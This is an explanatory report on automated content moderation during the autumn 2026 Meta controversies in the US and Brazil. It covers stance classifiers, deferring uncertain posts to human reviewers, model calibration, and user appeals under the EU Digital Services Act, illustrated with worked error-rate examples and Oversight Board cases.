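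Meta first suggested that very frequent posting, sharing or commenting had triggered its automated systems, but gave a different explanation the next day. Bloomberg's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) reports that Instagram's engineers found "reading" activity was responsible. The News International's *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account* (2026) explains that a tool linked to Claude, Anthropic's language model, had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times normal human speed. Torff's *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) quotes Meta's statement that the sudden bursts of requests "resembled automated bot traffic".

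If the second explanation is correct, the security system responded to the speed and pattern of requests, not to the coalition's opinions, so a better stance classifier would not have prevented the account suspension. The coalition also received reports that posts about No Kings and early voting were inaccessible or restricted, which Meta's explanation for the suspension does not cover.

In Brazil, the campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva accused Meta of favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, before the runoff on 25 October. Meta denied political bias and blamed unrelated technical faults, strict anti-fraud measures and efforts to comply with regulations (Savarese, 2026, *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil*). But it did not explain why its systems had recommended Bolsonaro's Instagram and WhatsApp channels, a practice that Brazil's electoral court had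 ruled illegal.

The translation error is the clearest case of a reversed stance. According to Wallace, the campaign's court filings cite comments such as "Flávio futuro presidiário!!", which means "Flávio, future prisoner!!". Meta's automatic translation changed this to "Flávio future president!!", turning a comment against Bolsonaro into one supporting him.

A stance classifier that received only the English translation would label the comment as supporting Bolsonaro, which would be correct for the translation but wrong for the original. A human reviewer who read only the translation would make the same mistake. The reported complaint was about the translations, not a moderation decision based on them. Most Brazilian voters could read the original Portuguese, so the direct effect on the election was probably small.

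The Oversight Board's co-chairs responded to the problems in both countries on 20 October, arguing that Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the No Kings error (Oversight Board, 2026). They also asked why the coalition was not in cross-check, a programme that lets Meta designate important civic groups so that a person reviews decisions about them before they take effect. In Lula's case, the Board thought the restrictions on his advertising accounts should have gone to an internal team of experts.

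It also criticised Meta for publishing figures, such as the number of ads stored or accounts removed, that show how much the company does but not how well. The Board had asked for better measures after Brazil's 2022 election. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the failures of autumn 2026 were unusual or just more visible because they affected a president and a national protest movement.

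### Human review within two hours

On 15 October, Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat the two candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Savarese (2026), in *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally*, reports that Meta's reply described a new system in which a person would check any automatic block or limit on a presidential campaign's advertising account within two hours. According to Wallace, this was one of 17 measures in Meta's filing.

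Such a check could quickly reverse a restriction like the one on Lula's advertising accounts. But as Meta described it, the check covered only the advertising accounts of presidential campaigns, so it would not protect an ordinary user whose joke about a candidate was removed. It also would not catch the translation error, because the software had not restricted an account and so had nothing to send to a reviewer.

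Two hours can also be too long. The No Kings account was visible again after about 90 minutes, so a similar promise would not necessarily have restored it any sooner. By then, organisers had lost their largest audience, at the height of the protests. Cross-check would have suited that case better if it had led a person to review the suspension before it took effect. The drawback of advance review is that a real attack or a dangerous post may stay up while the reviewer works.

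Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that Meta's response did not fully explain how its AI tool treated content about each candidate. They also argued that the errors differed between the candidates, which undermined Meta's explanation of technical faults. Different errors do not prove deliberate bias, since one fault can affect two campaigns differently if they use the platform differently. Bolsonaro's campaign also complained of unfair treatment. Lula won with 51.8% of the valid votes. In early November, the court had not yet decided whether to fine Meta.

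## Sending uncertain posts to human reviewers

Reviewers can read only a small share of what users publish, so a platform that wants them to check stance labels on ordinary posts has to choose which posts to send them. The table compares five arrangements, which a platform can also combine.

| Arrangement | What people do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review every flag | Check each post the model flags | It is expensive, and reviewers may simply approve the model's label |
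| Review low-confidence cases | Decide the posts on which the model is unsure | Confident mistakes go unchecked |
| Review by severity or reach | Start with the posts that could do most harm | Posts from small accounts may never get a review |
| Audit a sample | Re-examine random decisions to measure errors | Most individual mistakes stand |
| Write reference statements | Give the model an expert statement to compare posts with | Nobody reads the individual post |

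Very little of the evidence on sending uncertain posts to human reviewers concerns stance labels. Most of it comes from models that detect toxicity, hate speech or misinformation, and from experiments with human annotators.

### Reviewing every flag

According to *HateBuffer* (2025), a study on protecting moderators' mental health, X automatically handled only 0.25% of the posts flagged for hate speech in 2024, which left almost all of them for human review.

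The value of such review depends on how carefully people judge each post. In the earlier example, 10% of 100,000 posts endorse a false claim, and a stance classifier flags 18,200 posts as endorsing it, 9,000 of them wrongly. The table shows the result if reviewers judge 90% of posts correctly, and if they accept the model's label half the time without judging the post. A wrong flag counts as four units of harm and a missed endorsement as one.

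| | No review | Careful review | Label accepted in half the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags that remain | 9,000 | 900 | 4,950 |
| Correct flags dropped | 0 | 920 | 460 |
| Endorsements the model missed | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Share of remaining flags that are wrong | 49% | 10% | 36% |
| Total harm | 36,800 | 5,320 | 21,060 |

In the last column, reviewers approve 4,500 wrong flags without judging them and misjudge another 450. Careful review makes this classifier worth using, since the harm without the classifier would be 10,000 units. But if reviewers accept its label automatically in more than about 15% of cases, the platform would do better without the classifier, even before paying the reviewers.

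Experiments suggest that showing reviewers a model's label can influence the label they choose. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 people on tasks with several plausible answers. Some participants saw labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions made them more confident but not faster. Participants also adopted so many of them that the mix of labels changed.

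The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people received suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. Moderators may be especially prone to leaving such errors uncorrected, since research cited in *Power Echoes* (2026) shows that heavy workloads impair their attention and judgement.

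None of this research shows how often moderators accept a stance label without thinking, so the table's figure of one half is an assumption. A platform could measure the share by adding posts it knows are wrongly flagged to the queue. It could also ask reviewers for their own label before showing them the model's, and make rejecting a flag as quick as confirming it.

Using several reviewers for each post helps if they make mistakes independently. If three reviewers are each right 90% of the time, their majority decision is right 97.2% of the time, which would leave about 250 wrong flags instead of 900. But adding reviewers cannot correct a bias that most of them share. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) compared a group of reviewers matching Reddit's user base with a nationally representative group. When the majority of three reviewers decided, the Reddit-like group reduced the toxicity women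 perceived by 4.9 percentage points less than the representative group did. For men, the difference was 0.4 points. With 20 reviewers, the gap for women was still 4.7 points.

### How deferral works

Deferral means passing a case from the model to a human reviewer instead of deciding it automatically. It saves reviewers' time if the model can identify the posts on which it is likely to make a costly mistake. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, sets out the costs for toxic comments, and the same steps work for stance:

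1. The classifier estimates p, the probability that the post endorses the false claim.
2. The system calculates the expected harm of leaving the post alone, p × c_FN, and of flagging it, (1 − p) × c_FP.
3. It compares the smaller of these two numbers with the cost of a review, c_H.
4. If the review costs less, the post goes to a person. Otherwise, the system takes the less harmful action itself.

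Suppose a wrong flag counts as a loss of 4, a miss as 1 and a review as 0.4, and let p be the probability that a post should be flagged. At p = 0.2, the post stays up without review because the expected loss is 0.2, which is less than the loss from a review. At p = 0.7, leaving the post up has an expected loss of 0.7 and flagging it 1.2, so the system sends it to a reviewer. At p = 0.95, flagging has an expected loss of 0.2, so the system flags the post automatically. With these values, people review every post with p between 0.4 and 0.9.

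A simpler system uses one confidence threshold. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026), a study of posts that mix languages, defines confidence as the higher of the model's probabilities for "hate" and "not hate". The system sends posts with confidence below the threshold to review and allows or flags the rest according to the model's label.

To set a threshold, an operator decides what percentage of automatic decisions can be wrong, then tries different values on posts with known labels. Suppose the limit is 3%. On 1,000 test posts, a threshold of 0.85 might leave 750 automatic decisions, 45 of them wrong (6%). Raising the threshold to 0.95 might leave 550, with 16 wrong (2.9%). The operator would choose 0.95 and have people review the other 450.

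The mixed-language study used a threshold of 0.965, chosen on clean English text, in all its tests. A threshold chosen this way keeps mistakes within the limit only if new posts resemble the text used to set it. A new rumour or an unfamiliar dialect could make a stance classifier less accurate without making it less confident.

### Allowing for the reviewer's mistakes

A confidence threshold takes no account of whether a person would do better. Learned deferral does. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that combine people and models, explains that developers compare human decisions with the correct labels and train the system to predict who will handle each case better. For each post, the system's loss is

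L = (1 − d) × L_model + d × L_reviewer,

where d is 1 if the post goes to a reviewer and 0 if the model decides. Training looks for the classifier and the deferral rule that make the total loss as small as possible. Developers can train the classifier first and the rule afterwards, or both together. They can also set a budget for human reviews.

In the example above, suppose reviewers misjudge one post in ten, whatever its correct label. The expected cost of a review rises from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.1 × (p + 4 × (1 − p)). Review is then worthwhile only for posts with a probability between about 0.62 and 0.86. A post at 0.5 stays up without review, because reviewing it, including the risk of a mistaken decision, has a higher expected cost than leaving it up.

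Reviewers are more accurate on some posts than on others. If a team often misreads Nigerian Pidgin, a system that learns from reviewers' past mistakes could leave posts in Pidgin to the classifier or send them to someone who knows the language. But training such a system requires posts with both reviewers' decisions and correct labels, and reliable labels are hard to get for ambiguous jokes.

Reviewers' time is also limited. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) models a platform on which the software chooses the next post whenever a reviewer becomes free, and trains on the reviewers' labels. This could help a classifier learn about new rumours. But some errors could persist, because a model that misclassifies a certain kind of joke with high confidence will rarely send one to a reviewer who could correct it.

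### Whether models know when they are unsure

Sending posts to human reviewers when a model's confidence is low assumes that models are less confident when they are wrong. Wojtczak, McQuire and colleagues tested this in *Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation* (2026), using four OpenAI models and a panel of 18 people. They asked both the models and the people whether social media posts were misinformation, what the posters intended, how readers would react, and how confident they were in their answers.

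GPT-4 Turbo correctly identified whether a post was misinformation 67.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the panel. The published percentages fit a test of 61 posts, 44 of them misinformation, so the difference is about two posts, which is too small to show that people were better. Labeling every post as misinformation would have been correct 72% of the time. The researchers also chose the panel partly for its members' accuracy on this task, which inflates the human score.

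The results on confidence are more relevant to deferral. The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy was 0.72 for questions about a post's content. For questions about intent, which included interpreting sarcasm, it was 0.33, which could easily be due to chance. The models were sometimes very confident in wrong answers about intent. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better.

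Yadav tested a newer and much cheaper model on 142,658 news-site comments, each rated for toxicity by several people. The model's confidence was no better than chance at identifying the comments that divided the raters most. The model was often most confident about sarcastic or coded comments. In a random sample, when it gave a comment a 0.97 probability of being toxic, only about half the raters on average considered the comment toxic.

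Deferring uncertain posts to human reviewers could fail for stance classifiers for the same reason. Suppose a classifier labels the joke about cancelling the oncologist and buying a juicer as a sincere belief that carrot juice cures cancer, with 97% confidence. If the platform sends only posts below 96.5% confidence to reviewers, it would put a warning on the joke without any review.

The way developers train language models may be part of the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites research showing that training models to follow instructions and please users makes their probabilities less reliable. One reason is that the systems that score answers during training often give confident answers higher scores, whether or not they are correct. Asking a model to state its confidence in words can help, but that confidence also tends to be too high.

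Calibration varies between models. On a set of 56 comments, Yadav found that predicted probabilities differed from actual frequencies by an average of about 5 percentage points for the best-calibrated version of GPT-5.6, 16 for the cheap model and 17 for Claude Sonnet 5. The test was small, but it suggests that a platform should check the calibration of the model it uses rather than assume that a more expensive one is better calibrated.

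Asking a model several narrower questions can reveal uncertainty that a single answer doesn't show. Yadav had the cheap model judge six aspects of each comment, including whether it was a threat or an insult, and measured how uncertain the answers were overall. This identified divisive comments much better, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But on hate-speech comments from another platform, the score fell to 0.52. Questions about sarcasm and coded language did not help either. A platform would have to find out which questions work for stance.

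Confidence was more useful when mistakes were weighted by seriousness. When Yadav used it to choose which comments people should review, it gave about a third of the improvement over a random ranking that a perfect ranking would have given. This was partly luck. The test treated a missed toxic comment as five times as serious as a wrong removal, so the ideal threshold for removing a comment was about a 17% chance that it was toxic. Comments that the model scored near 0.5 were actually toxic about 24% of the time, which happened to be close to that threshold.

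A platform that considers wrong flags four times as bad as misses has a threshold of 0.8, and the same method could send its reviewers the wrong posts. Yadav therefore recommends calibrating the probabilities before sending reviewers the posts with the highest expected loss from an automatic mistake.

### Reviewing the most harmful or popular posts first

A platform can also rank posts by severity and by how many people may see them. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter was not detectably more likely to remove violent hateful tweets or those with more engagement.

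The best models could not replace reviewers, because no threshold caught most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many acceptable ones. Models mistook offensive tweets for hateful ones and misclassified tweets that only quoted hate speech. But they ranked tweets well, with about half of the hateful ones among the 3.2% that scored highest. Since only 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, a reviewer who read that group would find roughly one hateful tweet in every 22.

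Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which people reviewed tweets in order of predicted hatefulness and early engagement. With Twitter's reported number of moderators, the system prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets on average. It worked well for German but very poorly for Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Preventing 80% of engagement with hateful English tweets would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue.

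Ranking by reach suits false claims because a popular falsehood can mislead more people. But it does little for someone whose correction has few readers and was wrongly given a warning. The Elon Musk satire that Meta removed had fewer than 500 views. A post also stops gaining views once a platform removes it, so ranking by current views would put removed posts near the bottom of the queue. A platform could give removals a separate queue and rank them by how likely each removal is to be a mistake.

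### What Bluesky's moderators never see

Bluesky, a social network, publishes its moderation labels, so researchers can compare automated and human decisions on real posts. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) analysed 10.6 million labels from 2025. The labels describe kinds of harmful content, not stance. Software applies most labels for sexual images, graphic images and self-harm, while people apply those for rudeness, threats and intolerance. People also handle many labels for sexual drawings, often after an appeal.

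The researchers checked 1,000 labelled posts to estimate how often the labels were right. They also read 1,000 random posts to find harmful content that Bluesky had missed.

| | Mostly automated labels | Mostly human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Median delay | 5 to 10 seconds | 8 to 13 days |
| Labelled posts that the researchers also judged harmful | 90.3% | 75.5% |
| Harmful random posts that Bluesky had labelled | 6 of 10 | 0 of 17 |

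Software and people handle different content, so these figures do not show that software makes better decisions. A pornographic image is usually easier to judge than a rude reply. The researchers also saw replies without the surrounding conversation, which Bluesky's moderators may have seen. The researchers agreed with only 50.9% of the "rude" labels, and 97% of the posts in that group were replies.

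Bluesky's software also makes mistakes about context. When some users posted an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back to protest against the erasure of the history of slavery, the software gave their posts the self-harm label. This resembles putting a misinformation warning on a post that corrects a false claim, because the software responded to what the image showed and did not account for why people had posted it.

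Careful review cannot solve the problem in the last row of the table, because moderators mostly read posts that users report or software selects. If nobody reports a rude or threatening post, they will probably never see it. The sample is too small to show that they miss every such post. Even if they caught 16% of them, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the 17 sampled posts had been caught. Moderators could also easily miss a false claim that circulates among people who believe it, since few of them would report it.

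Deferral could catch some posts that the software misses. Singh and colleagues applied Bluesky's published rules to 336 unlabelled posts that resembled labelled ones, and found 36 unsafe posts that neither the rules nor Bluesky had flagged. In 22 cases, a score had come fairly close to the threshold, so sending near misses to reviewers might have caught them. In the other 14, the image classifier had detected something suggestive, but no rule used that information.

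Better models can also find more harmful posts. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave Gemini 3.5 Bluesky's rules and tested it on random posts. It found 67% of the harmful ones, compared with 12% for Bluesky's own system. But 45% of its flags were wrong, while Bluesky's few flags were all correct. A platform that switched to such a model would need reviewers to deal with many wrong flags.

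Of the five arrangements, only a random audit can find posts that everyone has missed, and only if it includes posts that nobody flagged or reported. Auditors should label each post before seeing the model's label. When Schroeder and colleagues scored models against labels from people who had seen model suggestions, the models appeared more accurate. A platform that shows auditors the model's labels first could therefore mistake their over-reliance on the model for good model performance.

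An audit of stance labels also needs more than one annotator. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) found that a language model's stance labels for Reddit comments about the Israel-Hamas war in Gaza matched a trained annotator's 87% of the time. Because only one person labelled the comments, some of the disagreements in the other 13% may come from the annotator's mistakes or from sarcastic comments with more than one reasonable reading.

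### Easy and hard cases

People sometimes disagree on the right decision. Majumdar and colleagues had two people judge posts that two models had classified differently. When one model classified a post as rude and the other as safe, the two people preferred the same decision in only 40% of cases.

In *Content moderation by LLM*, Huang (2025) argues that accuracy should not be moderation's only goal, partly because of hard cases. Huang notes that even the US Supreme Court was divided in 26 of the 43 free speech cases it decided over 20 years. Platforms also have to show that they use their power over speech legitimately. A system that is right 99.99% of the time could still be unfair if most of its mistakes affected one minority.

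Huang considers a case hard if it meets any of four conditions:

- The facts or context are unclear. "William is such a Cheesehead" may be a friendly remark about a Green Bay Packers fan or an old slur against Dutch people.
- The rule is vague, for example because it bans "praise" without explaining what counts.
- Several rules conflict. Facebook removed a famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, then restored it because of its historical importance.
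- Following the wording of a rule would defeat its purpose or violate a more important principle.

Huang wants decisions on easy cases to be accurate, fast and transparent. For hard cases, Huang wants experts to decide and the platform to give good reasons and let users take part, for instance by providing context or appealing. Language models can help by identifying hard cases, finding background information and drafting explanations.

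This division of labour fits stance labels fairly well. A post that says "5G causes Covid, wake up" needs a quick decision, while a sarcastic reply may need someone to read the whole conversation. But Huang mainly identifies hard cases by low model confidence, which is least reliable for sarcasm and intent. The article also suggests checking where a model and a human moderator disagree. That could catch mistakes the model makes with high confidence, but only on posts that a person has already judged.

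Huang's category also combines two different problems. People who know all the facts may still disagree about whether a platform should allow a shocking photograph. With a sarcastic post, the author usually knows which side they are on, and the difficulty is finding out. Accuracy still matters there. Explaining the warning thoughtfully to the author of the juicer joke would not make it right, but asking the author might show which side they were on.

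Experts are also too slow and scarce to review many posts. They can affect more decisions by writing the reference statements that a model uses, as in Contrastive Textual Deviation, where one confirmed sentence guides the classification of every post about a claim. Majumdar and colleagues provide some evidence that written guidance is worth the effort. When they added detailed rules to the definitions of harmful content, the share of posts that models flagged fell by roughly half and the models' F-scores improved by up to 25%. But a badly worded reference statement could cause the same mistake on thousands of posts, and the expert who wrote it would have to review some of them to find out.

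### The case for more automation

Supporters of automation can point to the cost of human review. Huang reports that ordinary moderators spend about 10 to 30 seconds on each item. At that speed, the 18,200 flags in the example would take 51 to 152 hours to review and cost roughly $1,000 to $3,000 at $20 an hour. The cheap model that Yadav tested costs $0.000025 per comment, so it could check all 100,000 posts for $2.50. That price weakens Huang's objection that language models would be too slow and expensive for easy cases.

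Bluesky's moderators typically take days to label a post, and a rumour can spread widely in that time. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, has argued that language models could make moderation more accurate and quicker to adapt at scale, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*. He also thinks they could explain decisions to users, but lists their performance in other languages and cultures as an open question.

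Models can be more consistent than people, though consistency helps only when the decision is right. Two of Meta's human reviewers reached opposite conclusions about the same video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament. In tests by Majumdar and colleagues, 95% to 96% of the models' decisions stayed the same when the researchers changed how much of Bluesky's policy was in the prompt.

Tonneau and colleagues reject fully automated moderation of hate speech in favor of keeping human review, concluding that without it more hate would stay online and more acceptable speech would be removed. Their tests included GPT-5.1 but not the strongest models of late 2026, which might narrow the gap with human review.

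The strongest argument for automation may be that reading hateful or violent posts all day can harm reviewers' mental health. Ranking posts by severity gives them the worst ones first. Automating the clearest cases would spare them some of this material. *HateBuffer* explores altering hateful text before moderators read it. This could protect them from slurs, but the altered text may lose the irony or exact quotation that shows the author's stance.

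## Notice and appeal under the EU's Digital Services Act

When a platform sends uncertain posts to reviewers before deciding, it has to guess which posts its classifier has misclassified. Appeals can also catch errors the classifier made with high confidence, because authors usually know when their posts have been misinterpreted. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to platforms generally since February 2024, gives users a right to an explanation and several ways to appeal. The Act covers all kinds of moderation decisions and does not mention stance, and the published figures do not count stance errors separately.

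### From removal to court

Suppose the author of the joke about cancelling the oncologist and buying a juicer lives in the EU. A stance classifier labels the joke as support for the claim that carrot juice cures cancer, and the platform removes it under its health misinformation rules. The text of the Act published by the Council of the European Union sets out what happens next.

Under Article 17, the platform must send the author a statement of reasons no later than the day the removal takes effect. The statement must identify the rule, explain why the post breaks it, give the facts the platform relied on and list the ways to appeal. It must also disclose any use of automated tools in the decision, including whether software detected the post, but Article 17 does not expressly require the platform to reveal the classifier's label.

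Article 20 gives the author at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. If the complaint contains sufficient grounds to conclude that the post broke no rule, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". The article does not specify how closely staff must examine the post, so a reviewer who approves the classifier's label within seconds might comply while correcting few of its errors.

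The author can also take the dispute to an independent out-of-court body under Article 21, with or without complaining to the platform first. National regulators certify these bodies. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, covers six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, and checks whether a decision followed the platform's own rules (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It does not take disputes about illegal content, which Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026) opened in September to handle.

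Finally, the author can go to court at any stage.

| Route | Who decides | Time limit for a decision | Cost to the user | Binding on the platform? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal complaint | The platform | None fixed, but it must be timely | Free | It is the platform's own decision |
| Out-of-court body | Independent reviewers | 90 days, or 180 for highly complex cases | Free or a nominal fee | No |
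| Court | A judge | Depends on national law | Depends on national law | Yes |

Few people would sue over one joke, so most authors depend on the two routes that cannot force the platform to restore a post.

People who report a post can use the same routes if the platform leaves it up. A doctor who reports a sincere claim about carrot juice can therefore challenge the decision if the classifier failed to recognize the post as an endorsement. The smallest companies must still give reasons for their decisions, but they are exempt from the duties on complaints and out-of-court disputes.

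### Warning labels and demotions

The right to an explanation covers "any restrictions of the visibility" of a post. Article 17 lists removal and demotion as examples, but not warning labels. A platform could argue that a label under a post everyone can still read does not restrict the post's visibility. That argument is weaker for a warning screen that hides a post until the reader clicks. Appeals Centre Europe has accepted disputes about warning screens and demotions since March 2026.

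The platform must also have acted because it considered the post illegal or against its terms. A company that lowers posts in the feed because a model predicts they are false might describe this as ordinary ranking.

| What the platform does with the joke | Does the Act give a right to reasons and an appeal? |
|---|---|
| Removes it | Yes |
| Shows it lower in the feed | Yes, if the reason is that the post is illegal or breaks the terms |
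| Hides it behind a warning screen | Probably |
| Adds a label beneath it | Unclear |
| Moves it up a fact-checker's queue | No, unless a restriction follows |

The uncertainty about labels matters especially for stance classifiers, because systems such as Contrastive Textual Deviation add warnings instead of removing posts. An author can see a label but may not notice that demotion has reduced a post's audience, so the right to appeal a demotion is of little use unless the platform sends the notice.

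### The duty to report error rates

Article 15 requires platforms to publish reports on their moderation. For automated tools, the reports must explain what the tools are for and which safeguards apply, and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". The article does not define the error rate, and at least four different rates could be calculated for the hypothetical classifier from earlier, which examined 100,000 posts, 10% of which endorsed a false claim.

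| Possible error rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of endorsements missed | 800 / 10,000 | 8% |
| Share of all posts labelled wrongly | 9,800 / 100,000 | 9.8% |
| Share of acceptable posts flagged | 9,000 / 90,000 | 10% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 9,000 / 18,200 | 49% |

A platform could truthfully report that this classifier is 90.2% accurate, even though half the authors it flagged had not endorsed the claim. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can prescribe templates for the reports, which makes companies easier to compare. But if a company gave a single accuracy figure for all its automated tools, accurate spam filters would still raise that figure and conceal a weak stance classifier.

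### How often users win

In the Act's first two years, users challenged 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Platforms reversed 30% of them.

The rate was higher in the second half of 2025. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the reports of the very large platforms that disclosed outcomes. They had reversed their decisions, at least in part, in 17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints, or 39.1%. The companies supplied these figures themselves, and TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of the total. Google Search alone logged 17.8 million complaints, and complaints about a search engine reveal little about how platforms interpret posts.

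Out-of-court bodies handle far fewer cases. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) gives a total of more than 1,800, but that figure probably covers a shorter period or fewer bodies, because Appeals Centre Europe alone made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. Its decisions took an average of 65 days.

In 72% of those decisions, the centre ruled for the user by default without reviewing the post, because the platform had not supplied it. The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the other 2,907 cases. Platforms lost 88% of all cases, including default decisions, so an overall figure for overturned decisions may mostly reflect platforms' failure to supply posts. The table shows results from the reviewed cases in which stance is most likely to matter.

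| Platform's decision | Cases reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removed under rules on dangerous organisations | 36 | 61% |
| Removed as hate speech | 77 | 45% |
| Removed as misinformation | 12 | 0% |
| Left up after a report of hate speech | 1,433 | 70% |
| Left up after a report of misinformation | 310 | 31% |

The centre does not record how many of these mistakes involved a misread stance. Rules on dangerous organisations often depend on whether the user supports the group, so the 22 wrong removals in the first row may include some misread stances. The centre found no wrong removals in the 12 misinformation disputes, but this is weak evidence that platforms rarely remove debunkings. Even if a fifth of such disputes involved a wrong removal, a sample of 12 would have about a 7% chance of containing none.

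Winning a dispute also does not guarantee that the post is restored. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares figures from several out-of-court dispute settlement bodies. Some of the researchers work for one of these bodies, User Rights in Berlin, so they have an interest in the system's success. In cases that User Rights handled, TikTok's final treatment of the content matched the recommended outcome almost 90% of the time, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. People who complained about Meta got what they wanted in fewer than 7% of cases.

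Appeals can work when the platform cooperates. TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech, and the user appealed to Appeals Centre Europe in March 2025. The centre received the post in May, found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and recommended restoring it and cancelling the penalty, which TikTok did. But Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram suspensions.

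The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which outside researchers completed in November 2026, identifies similar obstacles, including disagreements over which cases qualify, the exchange of information, fees and whether platforms carry out decisions.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

A reversal rate of 39% covers only the decisions that users appealed. People with a good case may be more or less likely to appeal than others, so the rate does not show that 39% of all moderation decisions are wrong.

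The hypothetical classifier makes 9,000 wrong flags and 9,200 correct ones. Suppose 5% of wrongly flagged authors appeal and 90% of those appeals succeed. Suppose also that authors who did endorse the claim win 10% of their appeals, because reviewers make mistakes. The table varies only how many of these correctly flagged authors appeal.

| | 1% of correctly flagged authors appeal | 20% of correctly flagged authors appeal |
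|---|---|---|
| Appeals against wrong flags | 450 | 450 |
| Appeals against correct flags | 92 | 1,840 |
| Reversals | 414 | 589 |
| Reversal rate | 76% | 26% |

In both columns, 49% of all flags are wrong. One platform has a reversal rate of 26% and the other 76% only because more users on the first appeal without good grounds, but the first might appear to have a much better classifier. The rate also depends on the reviewers. If they reject every appeal, it falls to zero and the classifier looks perfect. A random audit of flagged posts avoids the first problem because the sample doesn't depend on which users appeal.

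Reversals of flags also give no information about the 800 endorsements that the classifier missed.

### What appeals leave uncorrected

Under the same assumptions, individual appeals correct few of the wrong flags. Of the 9,000 wrongly flagged authors, 450 appeal and 405 win, which leaves 8,595 wrong flags in place.

If every justified appeal succeeded, the platform would correct only 45 more wrong flags. If one in ten of the 45 authors whose justified appeals now fail went to an out-of-court body, it would receive four or five cases. Doubling the share of authors who appeal would correct another 405 flags. Reducing the classifier's false positive rate from 10% to 9% would prevent 900 wrong flags without anyone having to appeal, more than twice the 405 that appeals now correct.

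The 5% is an assumption, and the real share probably varies between groups. People who write fluently in the platform's main languages, know their rights and depend on their accounts for income have more reason to appeal than someone who made a passing joke. If speakers of a dialect receive more wrong flags but appeal less, the appeals system will widen the gap in uncorrected errors between them and other users.

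### The Colombian police cartoon

The system that caused the mistakes may go uncorrected even after many successful appeals. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) concerns a drawing that a Facebook user posted in September 2020, during protests over a police killing. The drawing was based on the crest of Colombia's national police and showed three officers beating a person on the ground, with a caption that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick".

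Meta removed the cartoon 16 months later because it matched an image in a Media Matching Service bank, a store of digital fingerprints that software uses to find copies of known images. A human reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations, despite a safeguard that normally required two reviewers to agree. The software, which was not a stance classifier, applied one human judgement to every copy, whatever the person posting it had meant.

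Of the 215 people who appealed against removals of the cartoon, 210 won, but the image stayed in the bank, so the software could keep removing new copies. The user whose case reached the Board was one of the few who lost. Meta's reviewer upheld the removal but cited a different rule, on violence and incitement. Meta later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

Meta had a system for detecting such errors, and the number of successful appeals triggered an alert to its engineers at about the time Meta removed this user's post. But the image was still in the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case. Meta then restored the post and reversed all the other removals. It barred the Board from publishing the total number of removals, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of the affected users had appealed.

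Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, updated in 2023, describes several changes, including an "appeals circuit breaker" that more teams were expected to adopt. The circuit breaker pauses enforcement against a group of matching images after a small number of successful appeals so that people can review them again. Meta refused to publish error rates for its image-matching banks by type of rule, arguing that figures for one component could mislead because a later step may correct an earlier mistake. That is a reasonable point about classifiers whose flags people check, but in this case the later steps had also failed.

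A platform could also use a circuit breaker for stance labels if it grouped flags by claim. For example, it could pause automatic flags on a claim after 20 decided appeals if more than half had succeeded. In the example with 542 appeals, the pause would come after about 4% of the flags if authors appealed at once, and it could protect thousands of people who would never have appealed. However, the platform would also stop flagging posts that really endorsed the claim until reviewers had found the problem, so the method is better suited to flags that lead to warnings than to flags on posts that could cause immediate physical harm.

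### The Oversight Board beside the EU's routes

Unlike the out-of-court bodies, the Oversight Board reviews only Meta's decisions, takes cases from around the world and selects them itself. Its ruling on a post, unlike theirs, is binding on Meta, which must also consider applying it to identical posts in a similar context. Meta must respond to the Board's broader recommendations but does not have to follow them. Meta's refusal to publish error rates for the image banks was one such response.

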